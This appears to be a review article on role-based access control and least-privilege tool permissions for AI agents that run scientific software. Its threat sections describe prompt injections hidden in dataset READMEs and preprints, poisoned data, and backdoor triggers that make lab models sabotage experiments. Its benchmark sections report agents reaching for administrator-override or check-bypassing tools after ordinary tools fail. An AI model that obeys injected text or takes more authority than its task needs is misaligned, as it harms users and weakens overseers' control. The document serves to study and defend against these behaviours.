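# Role-based access control and least-privilege tool permissions for AI agents that use scientific software

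## Agents, scientific tools and the basic ideas of access control

Role-based access control (RBAC) determines who may do what on a computer system. Administrators attach permissions to roles, such as "data analyst" or "instrument operator", and people or programs get permissions only through the roles they hold. Banks and hospitals have used RBAC for decades. A newer use is limiting what AI agents can do. These are programs built on language models that now look up compounds, run chemistry codes, submit supercomputer jobs and, in a few laboratories, operate instruments. An agent with this much access can do damage, either by mistake or because someone manipulated it. The standard precaution is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its current task needs.

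Most access-control vocabulary predates AI agents and comes from military and commercial computing between 1972 and 1996. The work from that period consists of definitions and arguments, with very few experiments. Recent research on agents is mostly about where those ideas still apply.

### From a request to a tool call

An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines agentic computing as models that call tools repeatedly on a user's behalf. A tool is a software function that the agent can call, and a tool call is one request to run a named tool with given arguments. The model only produces text. An ordinary program reads that text, runs the requested function and adds the result to the model's context,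 the text it takes as input on its next turn.

Suppose a chemist asks an agent how much energy it takes to pull one electron off a molecule of phenol. A sensible run goes like this:

1. The agent calls a database tool with the name "phenol" and gets back a short string that encodes the structure.
2. It calls a second tool that turns the string into three-dimensional coordinates.
3. It calls a quantum chemistry code with the coordinates, a charge of 0 and a spin multiplicity of 1 (which means no unpaired electrons), and gets an energy.
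4. It calls the same code with the same coordinates, a charge of +1 and a multiplicity of 2, because the ion has one unpaired electron.
5. It subtracts the first energy from the second and reports the difference.

The model had no preset sequence to follow. It chose each step after seeing the previous result, and might have chosen differently if the database had returned two candidate compounds. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 58 papers, found that most chemistry agents follow some version of this loop of observing, planning, acting and revising. It also reports that many failures happen when the model picks the right tool but gives it a bad input. In the phenol task, a multiplicity of 3 at step 3 would run without an error message and return the energy of an excited state. Access control does not prevent this kind of mistake, because the agent was permitted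 to make the call.

The model also needs a list of the available tools. The common standard for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. A server offers the tools, and a client program acts for the agent. The client requests the list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of its arguments. The client adds these to the model's context. When the model selects a tool, the client sends the server a second kind of request, with the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs the function and returns a result or an error.

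An administrator can apply a permission at two points, by leaving a tool off the list the model receives or by refusing a call to it. Only the refusal is binding, because a model can produce the name of a tool that was never on its list. A server that shortens the list but runs every call it receives does not protect the tools it hides. Tool descriptions are also a risk because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, they are instructions from outside, and an agent has no good way to judge where an instruction came from.

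### The kinds of scientific tool

Scientific tools differ a great deal in what one call can change.

- **Literature and data access.** These tools search papers or look up compounds, proteins and spectra. A call mostly just reads, though some of the data may be confidential.
- **Simulation codes.** Quantum chemistry, molecular dynamics and docking (estimating how a small molecule sits in a protein) use up computer time and return numbers.
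- **Design tools.** These propose new molecules, proteins or synthesis routes, and the output can be sensitive in itself.
- **Code interpreters.** An interpreter runs whatever program the agent writes, so one permission can amount to hundreds.
- **Batch jobs.** The agent queues work on a supercomputer under somebody's account, and the job may still be running long after the agent has stopped.
- **Instruments.** Pumps, heaters, spectrometers and robot arms act on real material, and often nobody can undo the result.

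Published experience is spread unevenly across these kinds of system. Li and colleagues tallied which abilities, such as planning and memory, each surveyed system showed and how independently it worked. Of the 96 entries in the tally, 87 belonged to systems that assist people or work in software, and nine to systems that run physical experiments and respond to the outcome.

### Checking every request

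In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force studied how people with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might be hostile. Its report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), describes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The list can be pictured as a table in which each row is a user or program, each column is a file or device, and each cell holds the permitted operations.

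Anderson set three requirements for the monitor: it must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The report found that GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, did not meet them. GCOS III suspended the hardware's memory checks while running most of its own code, which came to some 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

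The size requirement rules out using a language model as the monitor. Christodorescu and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a different reason. If a probabilistic monitor correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized requests, an attacker will look for the 1% it allows. Training a model never to use a certain tool is still worth doing, but it only makes such calls less likely. The enforcement point, the software or hardware that can refuse a tool call, must be outside the model.

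The classic advice on what to put in the list comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017), a set of slides for a university security course, still reproduces the page with its eight design principles. One of them is least privilege, which the 1975 paper describes as using "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege.

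Two of the other principles matter as much for tools. Complete mediation means checking every access for authority and being wary of reusing an old result after someone's rights have changed. Fail-safe defaults mean that access is denied unless a rule allows it. A mistake in a list of permitted things shows up quickly because someone is refused and complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets people through unnoticed. A newly installed tool should therefore stay unavailable to an agent until someone has decided who may call it.

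### The confused deputy

A monitor can check every request and still allow one that it should refuse. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this with a "nearly true" story from the timesharing company Tymshare. The company's compiler collected statistics on its own use, so the administrators gave it permission to write files in its home directory. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

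Every check passed because the compiler made the request, and it had permission to access the billing file even though the user did not. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one to use. A program in that position is called a confused deputy. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names an object and carries permission to use it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, which the user did not have.

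An agent is at greater risk than the compiler because it does more than act on its user's requests with its own account's permissions. It also reads papers, web pages and tool results, any of which may contain a prompt injection (text that the agent mistakes for an instruction). Least privilege limits the damage a confused agent can do, but it doesn't prevent the confusion.

### Clearances and roles

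Filling in Anderson's table cell by cell is impractical for a large organization, so administrators need a shorter way to state who may do what. The military approach is to rank people and documents. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) presents the best-known mathematical model of this approach, and *Automated Proof of Bell-LaPadula Security Properties* (Cristiá and Rossi, 2020) restates it in modern form. Each person and document has a level *n* from an ordered scale, called a clearance for a person, and a set *c* of need-to-know categories. A person with (*n*₂, *c*₂) may read a document with (*n*₁, *c*₁) only if *n*₁ ≤ *n*₂ and *c*₁ ⊆ *c*₂. A further condition, the \*-property (read "star property"), bars a program from reading secret files while it can write to less secret ones, because it could copy from one to the other.

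For tools, the ordering of levels is the useful part. Each tool gets a level and each agent gets a clearance, and an agent can use a tool only if its clearance is at least as high as the tool's level.

*Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) argues that access control built around who can read what suits armies better than most other organizations. Banks and hospitals care more about who can perform which acts, and read and write permissions describe those acts too crudely. For example, a bank teller who records deposits and an accounting supervisor who records corrections need the same read and write access to the same files, but each may run a different procedure. Ferraiolo and Kuhn therefore attached permissions to whole transactions and grouped the transactions into roles. A doctor may prescribe a drug, for instance, while a pharmacist may dispense it but not prescribe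 it. This approach carries over naturally to agents because a tool call is already a named procedure.

The usual formal statement is the base model of Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*. It has a set of users *U*, a set of roles *R*, a set of permissions *P* and a set of sessions *S*, with two assignment relations:

- *UA* ⊆ *U* × *R* records which users hold which roles.
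- *PA* ⊆ *P* × *R* records which permissions belong to which roles.

Both are many-to-many. A session *s* belongs to a single user, user(*s*), and has a set of active roles, roles(*s*), drawn from the roles which that user holds:

roles(*s*) ⊆ { *r* : (user(*s*), *r*) ∈ *UA* }

The permissions available in the session are the union of those of its active roles:

perms(*s*) = { *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ *PA* for some *r* ∈ roles(*s*) }

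Sandhu and colleagues had human users in mind but noted that the concept extends to "intelligent autonomous agents". Here, the user is an agent, and each permission is the right to call one tool. Sessions support least privilege because a user who holds five roles can activate only one of them. The base model leaves that choice to the user, which is reasonable for a person but a poor default for an agent, because the agent could be misled by a document into activating its most powerful role. A human or a separate program should activate the agent's roles instead. An American standards body adopted RBAC as an industry standard in 2004, according to NIST, the US standards institute where Ferraiolo and Kuhn worked.

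### The combined rule

A system can use both roles and clearances. Sandhu and colleagues allow for systems that run several kinds of access control at once and grant a request only if all of them permit it. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's model, a user can run a transaction only if an active role contains it, but additional conditions can still block the transaction. For example, a trainee supervisor can have the supervisor's role without access to some of its transactions.

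For tool calls, it makes sense to combine three tests. With *s* the agent's session, *t* the tool and *x* the arguments, the enforcement point allows the call if and only if

1. some role in roles(*s*) contains *t*,
2. clearance(*s*) ≥ level(*t*), and
3. *x* satisfies the conditions attached to *t*.

An agent's role describes its work, and its clearance describes how far the organization trusts it. For example, a toxicity predictor might require the role "toxicologist" and a clearance of at least 2, and accept at most 100 molecules per call. An agent with the role "data analyst" and clearance 3 can't use it, because the tool isn't part of its job, even though its clearance is high enough. A newly installed agent with the role "toxicologist" and clearance 1 can't use it either, because the organization doesn't yet trust it with tools at that level. A toxicologist agent with clearance 2 can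 call the predictor with 40 molecules, but a call with 4,000 is refused.

Doing all of this with roles alone would require a separate role for each job and level, such as "toxicologist, level 1" and "toxicologist, level 2". Ten jobs and four levels would need up to 40 roles, while the separate scheme needs ten roles and one number per agent. Adding limits on arguments would multiply the number of roles again.

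The third test is a step towards attribute-based access control (ABAC), which decides each request based on properties of the requester, the tool, the arguments and the situation. ABAC can use facts that a role leaves out, such as whether the user belongs to the project that owns the molecules, how much of the computing budget is left, and whether the fume hood is closed. It can also express the whole combined rule, since a role and a clearance are both properties of the requester.

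The best argument for roles is that people have to review permissions. Sandhu and colleagues held that it should be about as easy to find out what a role permits as who has it. If access depends only on free-form conditions, a reviewer can't tell what an agent can do without specifying the time, the project and the arguments. Many designers want both roles and conditions, and an archived NIST page describes work on revising the RBAC standard to combine them. The combined rule is a modest version of that compromise, since it adds conditions only on top of roles that a reviewer can read from a list.

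### Why agents strain these models

Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent with a phone app. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can check them against the code. An agent's task comes from the user's request and may change with the next one, so there is no equivalent code to check. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Least privilege here means access to that one page and write access to its comment box, and nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should lose write access. No one could have worked out either policy before the user typed the request.

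The phenol agent has the same problem. If it needs the quantum chemistry code on Monday and only the literature on Tuesday, a role that covers both days grants more access than it needs on either day. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international statement of AI safety research priorities, defines least privilege for agents by the current task and context, with a scope that changes as the task does.

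*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) proposes setting permissions separately for each step of a task. If an agent has to add up a cost and then email the total, it should have the calculator but no access to email during the first step, so that it can't carry out an injected instruction to send a message. The paper also keeps roles, to define what an agent may ever do. This division seems right. An administrator can write and check a role in advance, but the system has to work out the narrower permissions for each task on the spot, often from a vague request. If it makes them too narrow, the agent can't finish the job.

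Access control had to deal with unpredictable behavior before AI agents existed. Anderson's panel was worried about hostile users running arbitrary programs, which nobody could read in advance. A reference monitor checks each request as it arrives, so it doesn't need to predict the next one. This approach carries over to agents nearly intact, at least where the tools are named functions with clear arguments, such as a docking run or a database query. The list of permissions that the monitor consults is harder to get right, because an administrator has to write much of it before anyone knows the agent's next task.

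## What tool permissions are meant to prevent

An administrator who has to write permissions before knowing an agent's next task needs to know what those permissions should prevent. Seven threats cover most of what can go wrong with scientific tools. The agent may make an honest mistake or use a more powerful tool than its task needs. A paper or data file may contain a prompt injection. A user may use the agent to access data or tools they aren't cleared for. The agent may use up a computing budget, damage an instrument, or help someone misuse a dual-use tool, meaning one that serves legitimate research but could also help cause serious harm.

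Researchers have measured the second of these, excess power, in controlled experiments with office and software tools. For most of the others, the evidence from scientific settings consists of arguments, prototypes and reports from single laboratories.

### A taxonomy from Argonne

*Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026), by Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick of Argonne National Laboratory, presents a list of threats drawn up specifically for science and sorted by when the attack happens.

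Four threats arise while the model is in use. "Scientific narrative manipulation" produces false findings, such as a plausible compound that doesn't exist. A "data confidentiality breach" might leak patient details from clinical trial notes. In "ethical compliance evasion", someone uses prompts to get around the model's safety training, for example to get instructions for making a hazardous substance. "Computational resource disruption" could happen when a malformed protein structure file triggers an enormous calculation on a shared supercomputer.

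The other four attacks target the model's training or its sources. An attacker could slip fabricated trial results into the training data, or plant a hidden trigger that makes a laboratory model sabotage the experiment when a certain chemical identifier appears. Someone could also put false findings into a database that the model searches, or distribute a model file that runs malicious code when a research cluster loads it.

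This conceptual paper reports no experiments, and its only demonstration is a figure of sample prompts given to three models that are now old. Argonne National Laboratory's *Making LLMs Safer for Scientific Applications*, which describes a June 2026 presentation of the work, says the team is still building a prototype of the defences. The taxonomy is therefore a checklist of what can happen, without data on how often it does.

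The classification also has two gaps that matter for permissions. It treats honest errors mostly as false statements, but an agent with tools can also take wrong actions. It also has no category for an agent that uses more power than it needs. The division by time is a bit awkward, since an agent reads a poisoned literature database while it works, long after training. For an administrator, the more useful question is whether the attack ends in a tool call that the enforcement point can recognise as forbidden. Permissions can't repair a model with a hidden trigger, but they determine which instruments it can reach when the trigger goes off.

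### Honest mistakes and damaged equipment

The best breakdown of honest mistakes on a real instrument comes from Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*. An atomic force microscope maps a surface with a very fine tip. The researchers gave agents 100 tasks on one and ran each task three times. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the failure rates are history, but the kinds of failure are still informative. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, failed in 29% of the 300 trials:

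- 21.7% of trials failed because of faulty code.
- 5.7% failed because the agent didn't follow its instructions.
- 1.3% failed because the system passed the task to the wrong specialised agent.
- 0.3%, a single trial, failed because of the wrong tool.

A role that only lists permitted tools would have prevented almost none of these failures. Limits on arguments might have caught some of the faulty code, at least where a number was outside a safe range. The instruction failures are more worrying. Mandal and colleagues call this behavior "sleepwalking" and consider it a safety concern for automated laboratories.

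Newer agents do better. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026), agents conditioned the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, but they sometimes noticed abnormal behavior and couldn't work out the cause from their readings. An enforcement point usually has only those same readings, so it can refuse a voltage that is always dangerous but not one that is dangerous only because of the tip's current, unmeasured condition.

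*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear threat model for an agent that runs experiments on trapped ions. The paper assumes that the agent isn't malicious but may send unsafe commands because it reasoned badly or read adversarial text in a log or error message. The system's filter protects the hardware, for example by capping radio-frequency power, but doesn't judge whether an experiment is sensible. This seems like the right scope for the filter, because people can check a power cap but not scientific judgment.

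Nobody has good figures for how often an attacker could get an agent to break equipment. *APEXA* (2026), which describes agents that process data at a synchrotron (a large X-ray source), points out that existing attack tests use digital tools, where failure means leaked information. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026), about a small agent-run device that monitors fruit fly development, nevertheless argues that safeguards in the model don't replace operating-system permissions and explicit limits on authority.

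### Instructions and false data from outside

Research agents read a lot of material from strangers. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) lists paper PDFs, notes that accompany datasets, code repositories and tool results as places where someone could hide a prompt injection. In one hypothetical example, text in a dataset's README file makes an analysis agent silently leave out inconvenient rows. Similar attacks have already been tried, as *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) reports that some authors hid commands in their preprints to sway AI reviewers.

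Permissions stop a prompt injection that requires a tool the agent doesn't have, such as email. They do very little in the README example, because leaving out rows is a normal part of data analysis and the agent does it with the same tool it would use for a legitimate analysis.

False data can do the same damage even if it contains no instructions. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) describes "indirect data poisoning", in which an adversary uploads manipulated data to an open platform, an agent finds and analyses it, and honest scientists publish the result as their own independent finding. The agent has permission for every call it makes. An administrator could reduce the risk somewhat by restricting the agent to vetted repositories, but these can hold bad data too.

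### Users without clearance and exhausted budgets

The confused deputy problem also arises when several people share one agent. Suppose a hospital's research agent can query patient-level trial data, and a student with clearance only for summary statistics asks it about a particular patient. If the enforcement point checks only the agent's permissions, the query goes through. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* describes the risks in a pathology laboratory, where an agent may have access to protected health information, messaging systems and clinical test ordering.

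The remedy is to check the user's clearance as well as the agent's. This check doesn't cover information already in the agent's context, perhaps from an earlier task for someone else. The agent can repeat that information in its answer without calling any tool. Bell and LaPadula's \*-property was designed to block this kind of leak.

An agent can use up a group's computing time without any attacker being involved. If a simulation fails to converge, the agent might resubmit it overnight with a finer grid each time, and each job would be a permitted call. Permission to run the code therefore needs a limit, such as 500 core-hours per day. The agent could still waste computing time, but only up to that limit. Chaturvedi and colleagues found almost no benchmarks for this threat in science.

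### Taking more power than the task needs

An agent can stay within its permissions and still use far more power than it needs. In June 2026, Yang, Bu and colleagues ran the main experiment on this, reported in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. They built ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios in eight areas, none of them a natural science: business, coding, databases, education, government, healthcare, infrastructure and media.

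Each scenario has a user request, three standard tools and three "risk" tools, which have wider access, make more lasting changes or skip safety checks. Two AI judges and then human reviewers confirmed that any one of the six tools can complete the task, so an agent never needs a risk tool.

Choosing a tool is over-privileged if a tool with a lower privilege level could do the job and the agent hasn't yet ruled it out. In practice, the benchmark treats a standard tool as ruled out once the agent has tried it. An agent has five turns, and its score is the share of scenarios in which it calls a risk tool while at least one standard tool remains untried.

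In one scenario, a user asks an agent to enrol a student in an introductory biology course. The agent calls the normal advising tool, which returns an error saying that the service is temporarily unreachable and to retry. Instead, the agent immediately calls an administrator's tool that overrides every enrolment check, without trying the two other ordinary enrolment tools. A chemistry agent would be acting similarly if a compound database timed out and it then used a command line with access to the whole file system.

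Six of the eleven models made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of scenarios. Two small open models did worst, Qwen3-8B at 64.9% and LLaMA-3.1-8B at 55.9%, while GLM-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Models were most likely to choose tools that gave them administrator authority or bypassed a safety check.

These rates don't describe ordinary working conditions, because Yang and colleagues programmed every standard tool to fail the first time the agent called it. A second call would succeed, and risk tools always worked the first time. GPT-5.2 turned to risk tools more often as failures added up. It went straight to a risk tool in 5 scenarios, did so after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

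A proper comparison needs a version without failures, which Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* Qwen3-8B made over-privileged choices in 56.6% of scenarios with failures, but used a risk tool in only 8.1% without them. For a larger Qwen model, the figures were 63.4% and 6.1%. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 12.9% either way, far below the 55.9% in the original study, so any single model's rate should be read with some caution. The comparison covered only three models, all small enough to run on a laptop.

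Agents probably use more access than they need even when nothing goes wrong. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier models on email, online shopping and file management, with nothing broken and no attackers. When choosing from a library of skills (written procedures for a type of task), the models failed 35.5% to 52.7% of the time, nearly always by picking a broader skill than necessary. When choosing tools for a skill they had already received, they went beyond the minimum in 44% to 61% of cases.

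Two differences between the benchmarks probably explain much of the gap in their results. FORTIS deliberately makes broad tools convenient by requiring fewer arguments, whereas ToolPrivBench describes all its tools neutrally. FORTIS is also stricter, because it counts any tool outside the minimum set as excessive. Real scientific software is more like FORTIS in how convenient its broad tools are, since one general command line is usually easier to use than five narrow functions.

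### Attempts to train or prompt it away

Ordinary safety training doesn't fix the problem of over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. One model's score on a test of harmful behavior fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model also became much less harmful, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because a task like enrolling a student doesn't look harmful.

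Telling the model to prefer the least powerful tool helps, but less once calls start failing. Yang and colleagues therefore trained three small models to prefer standard tools, first with worked examples and then with rewards. A model earned 1 point for finishing with standard tools only and lost 1 point for using a risk tool too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its general abilities barely changed. However, the standard tools in the training scenarios also failed once and then worked, just as in the test, so the models may have learned to handle that pattern more than they learned restraint.

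Later work gives some support to this suspicion. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks of their own. They scored each run from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority:

- changing data
- running code
- reaching outside the environment
- reading secrets
- affecting a wide area
- leaving lasting effects

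They then subtracted the authority the task legitimately needed and penalised only the excess. On their own test tasks, the share of runs that finished without excess authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. That result came from the best of three training runs, and the other two did clearly worse on a smaller test.

On ToolPrivBench the same model's rate hardly changed, going from 45.2% to 45.0%. Tu and Tu then trained it on 400 more tasks, half of which imitated ToolPrivBench, and the rate fell to 38.1%, or 26.7% with an added instruction to use the least privilege. They recommend the training as an extra layer, not as a replacement for permission gates.

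A simpler approach is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues labeled every tool description in ToolPrivBench with a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They tested eight models with no help, with the labels, with an instruction to use the least privilege, and with both. A fifth condition used labels about response time to check whether any extra text would have the same effect as the privilege labels. The response-time labels did not have that effect, and they made two of the models significantly worse.

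Privilege labels reduced over-privileged choices on every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely made any. But Parkinson and colleagues also counted something that the original score leaves out. An agent that tries all three standard tools once and then uses a risk tool gets a clean score, even though retrying any of the three would have worked. Kimi K2.5 made an over-privileged choice in 18.0% of scenarios by the original measure, and used a risk tool at some point in 87.3%. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, show what each kind of help did:

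| Help given to Qwen3.5-397B | Risk tool before trying all standard tools | Risk tool at any point | Finished without a risk tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone mostly delayed the use of risk tools, while the labels and instruction together often prevented it. This was the best result for any model that started with a serious problem, but the model still used a risk tool in 39% of scenarios. The labels were also ideal, since they separated standard from risk tools perfectly in every scenario, although most of the benefit remained in a smaller test that replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers.

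Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a different weakness. It completed only 19.9% of scenarios without help because it usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. In a laboratory, stopping and reporting is often the desired behavior.

Labels and instructions take little effort to add, so there is little reason not to use them in addition to leaving unneeded tools out of the role.

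### Misuse of dual-use tools

In the threats described so far, the user usually means well, but someone using a dual-use tool may intend harm. The expertise needed to choose and run the right program has traditionally been a barrier to using specialised biological software. Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, tested whether agents lower that barrier. RAND published their report, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, in June 2026.

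Researchers gave seven agents 61 questions about which tool suits a given job. Many scored around 80% when asked directly about a tool's function, but all did worse when they had to work out the right tool from a description of a biological design problem. When the agents were then asked to carry out basic tasks with two biological tools, they often succeeded, but not reliably. Many of the failures came from data-handling mistakes that a person watching could have corrected.

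Lee and colleagues conclude that agents can already manage the first steps with such tools, which could make them easier for non-experts to use. The test doesn't show that anyone could make something dangerous this way. The researchers had installed the tools in advance, ran no laboratory experiments and didn't check whether the agents' designs would work. But they also didn't let a human guide the agents or try to get around refusals, and both could improve the results.

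If agents supply some of the expertise a user lacks, access to the tool becomes a more important barrier. Model refusals are not a good substitute for controlling that access. The leading closed models (those available only through the developer's service) often refused the riskier tasks, but refusals varied between models, and a user can switch to another one. A model also cannot reliably distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone impersonating one. A permission enforced at the tool applies to every model and can depend on a verified identity, which is the idea behind managed access to biological tools.

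An institution can enforce permissions on the copy of a tool on its own servers, but not on a public copy that someone downloads. Harm may also come from a series of steps. *Risks of AI scientists* notes that individually benign actions can be harmful in context.

### What a permission can do about each threat

For most of the threats, a permission can stop one part, only limit the damage from another, and has no effect on a third. In this table, "permission" includes limits on arguments and checks on the user's clearance.

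| Threat | Stop it | Limit the damage | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Calls to tools outside the role, or with arguments outside the limits | Bad calls within the limits | Valid-looking but wrong inputs, such as the wrong spin multiplicity |
| More power than needed | Stronger tools that the role leaves out | Stronger tools with tight limits on their arguments | The choice between two equally permitted tools |
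| Prompt injection | Injected calls to tools the agent lacks | Injected calls to tools it has | Slanted summaries and omitted data |
| User without clearance | Queries above the user's clearance | The amount of data each query returns | Information already in the agent's context |
| Exhausted computing time | Jobs beyond the budget | Waste within the budget | Poor choices about which calculations to run |
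| Damaged equipment | Commands outside the safe range | The speed and force of permitted movements | Faults that no sensor detects |
| Misuse of dual-use tools | Calls by people or agents without clearance | How much a cleared user can produce | Copies of the tool that run elsewhere |
| Wrong scientific conclusions drawn with permitted tools | – | – | Poisoned data, misread results and bad reasoning |

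## Sorting tools by risk and writing the roles

A role keeps an agent away from a tool only if somebody has left that tool out of it, so an administrator has to go through the tools and decide. The work goes in this order:

1. List every tool the agent can reach.
2. Label each tool by the harm that one call can do.
3. Group the agents' tasks into roles, and give each role the tools its tasks need.
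4. Set a level for each tool and a clearance for each agent.
5. Add conditions on the arguments.
6. Replay recorded tasks to see what the new rules would refuse.

Most measurements relevant to these steps come from email, calendars and other office software, often with synthetic requests, so applying them to scientific tools takes some extrapolation.

### Listing the tools

The first list of an agent's tools is often wrong, because documentation goes out of date and outside servers can add tools at any time. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a Fujitsu system that builds the list in two steps. A program scans the agent's source code for anything that looks like a tool. A language model then writes a request for each candidate, and the tool stays on the list only if a trial run shows the agent calling it. Across 500 test agents, the system found 99.7% of the tools and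 listed none that didn't exist. Without the trial runs, the list had about 3.5 false entries for every real tool.

The scan misses tools that the source code doesn't mention. When Betser and colleagues deleted half of a 20-tool list, the system's own search recovered about a fifth of the missing tools, but it recovered nearly all of them when given a list of names to check. It is therefore worth asking the people who run the laboratory which tools they have connected.

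Scientific software can make the list of tools very long, and a group can now acquire tools much faster than anyone can review them. *ToolRosella* (Di, Yuan et al., 2026) turned 122 public code repositories into 1,580 tools that agents can call. Software converted 75 of the repositories automatically, in about seven minutes each, and engineers converted the rest.

### What to put on a label

Six properties cover most of what matters about a scientific tool.

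| Property | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing | Looking up a boiling point | Overwriting a spectrum |
| Reversibility | Editing a notebook that keeps old versions | Deleting the only copy of raw data |
| Cost | A calculation that takes seconds | A week on a thousand processor cores |
| Physical effect | Simulating a reaction | Heating a flask |
| Data sensitivity | Public crystal structures | Patient records or unpublished compounds |
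| Dual-use hazard | Predicting solubility | Planning a route to a toxic compound |

Whether a tool reads or writes is the easiest property to judge, and some systems sort tools by that alone. By default, AgenTRIM labels tools that only read as low risk and tools that make lasting changes as high risk. In tests with prompt injections, most of the attacks that still succeeded used the same hidden instruction, which asked the agent to visit a website. The tool for visiting websites counted as low risk because it only reads. The instruction worked about half the time in the 21 tasks that contained it, while other attacks succeeded in fewer than 1% of the remaining 606 tasks.

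This default would do even worse in chemistry. It would label a toxicity predictor and a program that plans synthesis routes as low-risk because neither changes anything on a computer, although they may be the group's most sensitive tools.

Tools should have a separate label for reversibility because it determines where human review is worth the delay. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, advises customers to have a person review an agent's high-risk changes and warns against skipping that review when an action is difficult or impossible to reverse.

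The administrator can combine a tool's six labels into one risk level by scoring each property and taking the highest score. Averaging the scores would be a mistake, because five harmless properties would hide a dangerous one. The separate labels are still useful for choosing argument conditions, such as a budget for a tool with a high cost or a safe range for one with a physical effect.

A tool's risk level should reflect the most harmful call it accepts. A database tool that runs any command can delete tables as well as read them. The administrator can label it as a write tool or split it into two tools, one of them read-only.

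### Who decides

An administrator can write the labels and permissions by hand, ask a language model for them, or derive them from the tools' interfaces.

Sorting tools by hand draws on knowledge that only the laboratory's staff have, such as which pump tends to stick. At five minutes per tool, sorting ToolRosella's collection would take about 130 hours, and the staff would have to start again with every update.

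*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compares the other two approaches to permissions. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets an app act on a user's account without knowing the password. Each service defines permissions called scopes and publishes which operations each scope allows. MiniScope ranks one scope as broader than another if it allows everything the other allows and more.

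Before acting, the agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan, where a scope's cost is the number of operations it allows. Let *x*ᵥ be 1 if MiniScope selects scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is to

minimise Σᵥ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

so that, for every call in the plan, at least one selected scope allows it. The user then approves or refuses any scope that the agent doesn't already have.

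Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give an agent more access than choosing scopes for the whole task together. Suppose an agent has to read a spectrum and download it. One scope allows reading plus three other operations, a second allows downloading plus four different ones, and a third allows both plus four others. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call allows the agent nine operations, while the third scope alone would allow six.

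Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Google Drive, and asked five language models to choose the scopes instead. The three commercial models, all from 2025, matched MiniScope's answer on 70% to 83% of requests, while the two open models matched it on 20% to 34%. The commercial models mostly erred by granting too much access. On requests that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 1.12 times as many operations as MiniScope's, and the choices of Qwen3-30B, a small open model, allowed 2.19 times as many.

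No other method could beat MiniScope in this comparison, because MiniScope's own output was the standard. The paper's findings about real products are more persuasive. Zhu and colleagues found that six of the connectors linking ChatGPT and Claude to outside services requested more permissions than their functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, and it could delete email although its interface advertised only reading.

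MiniScope added just 1% to 6% to response time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

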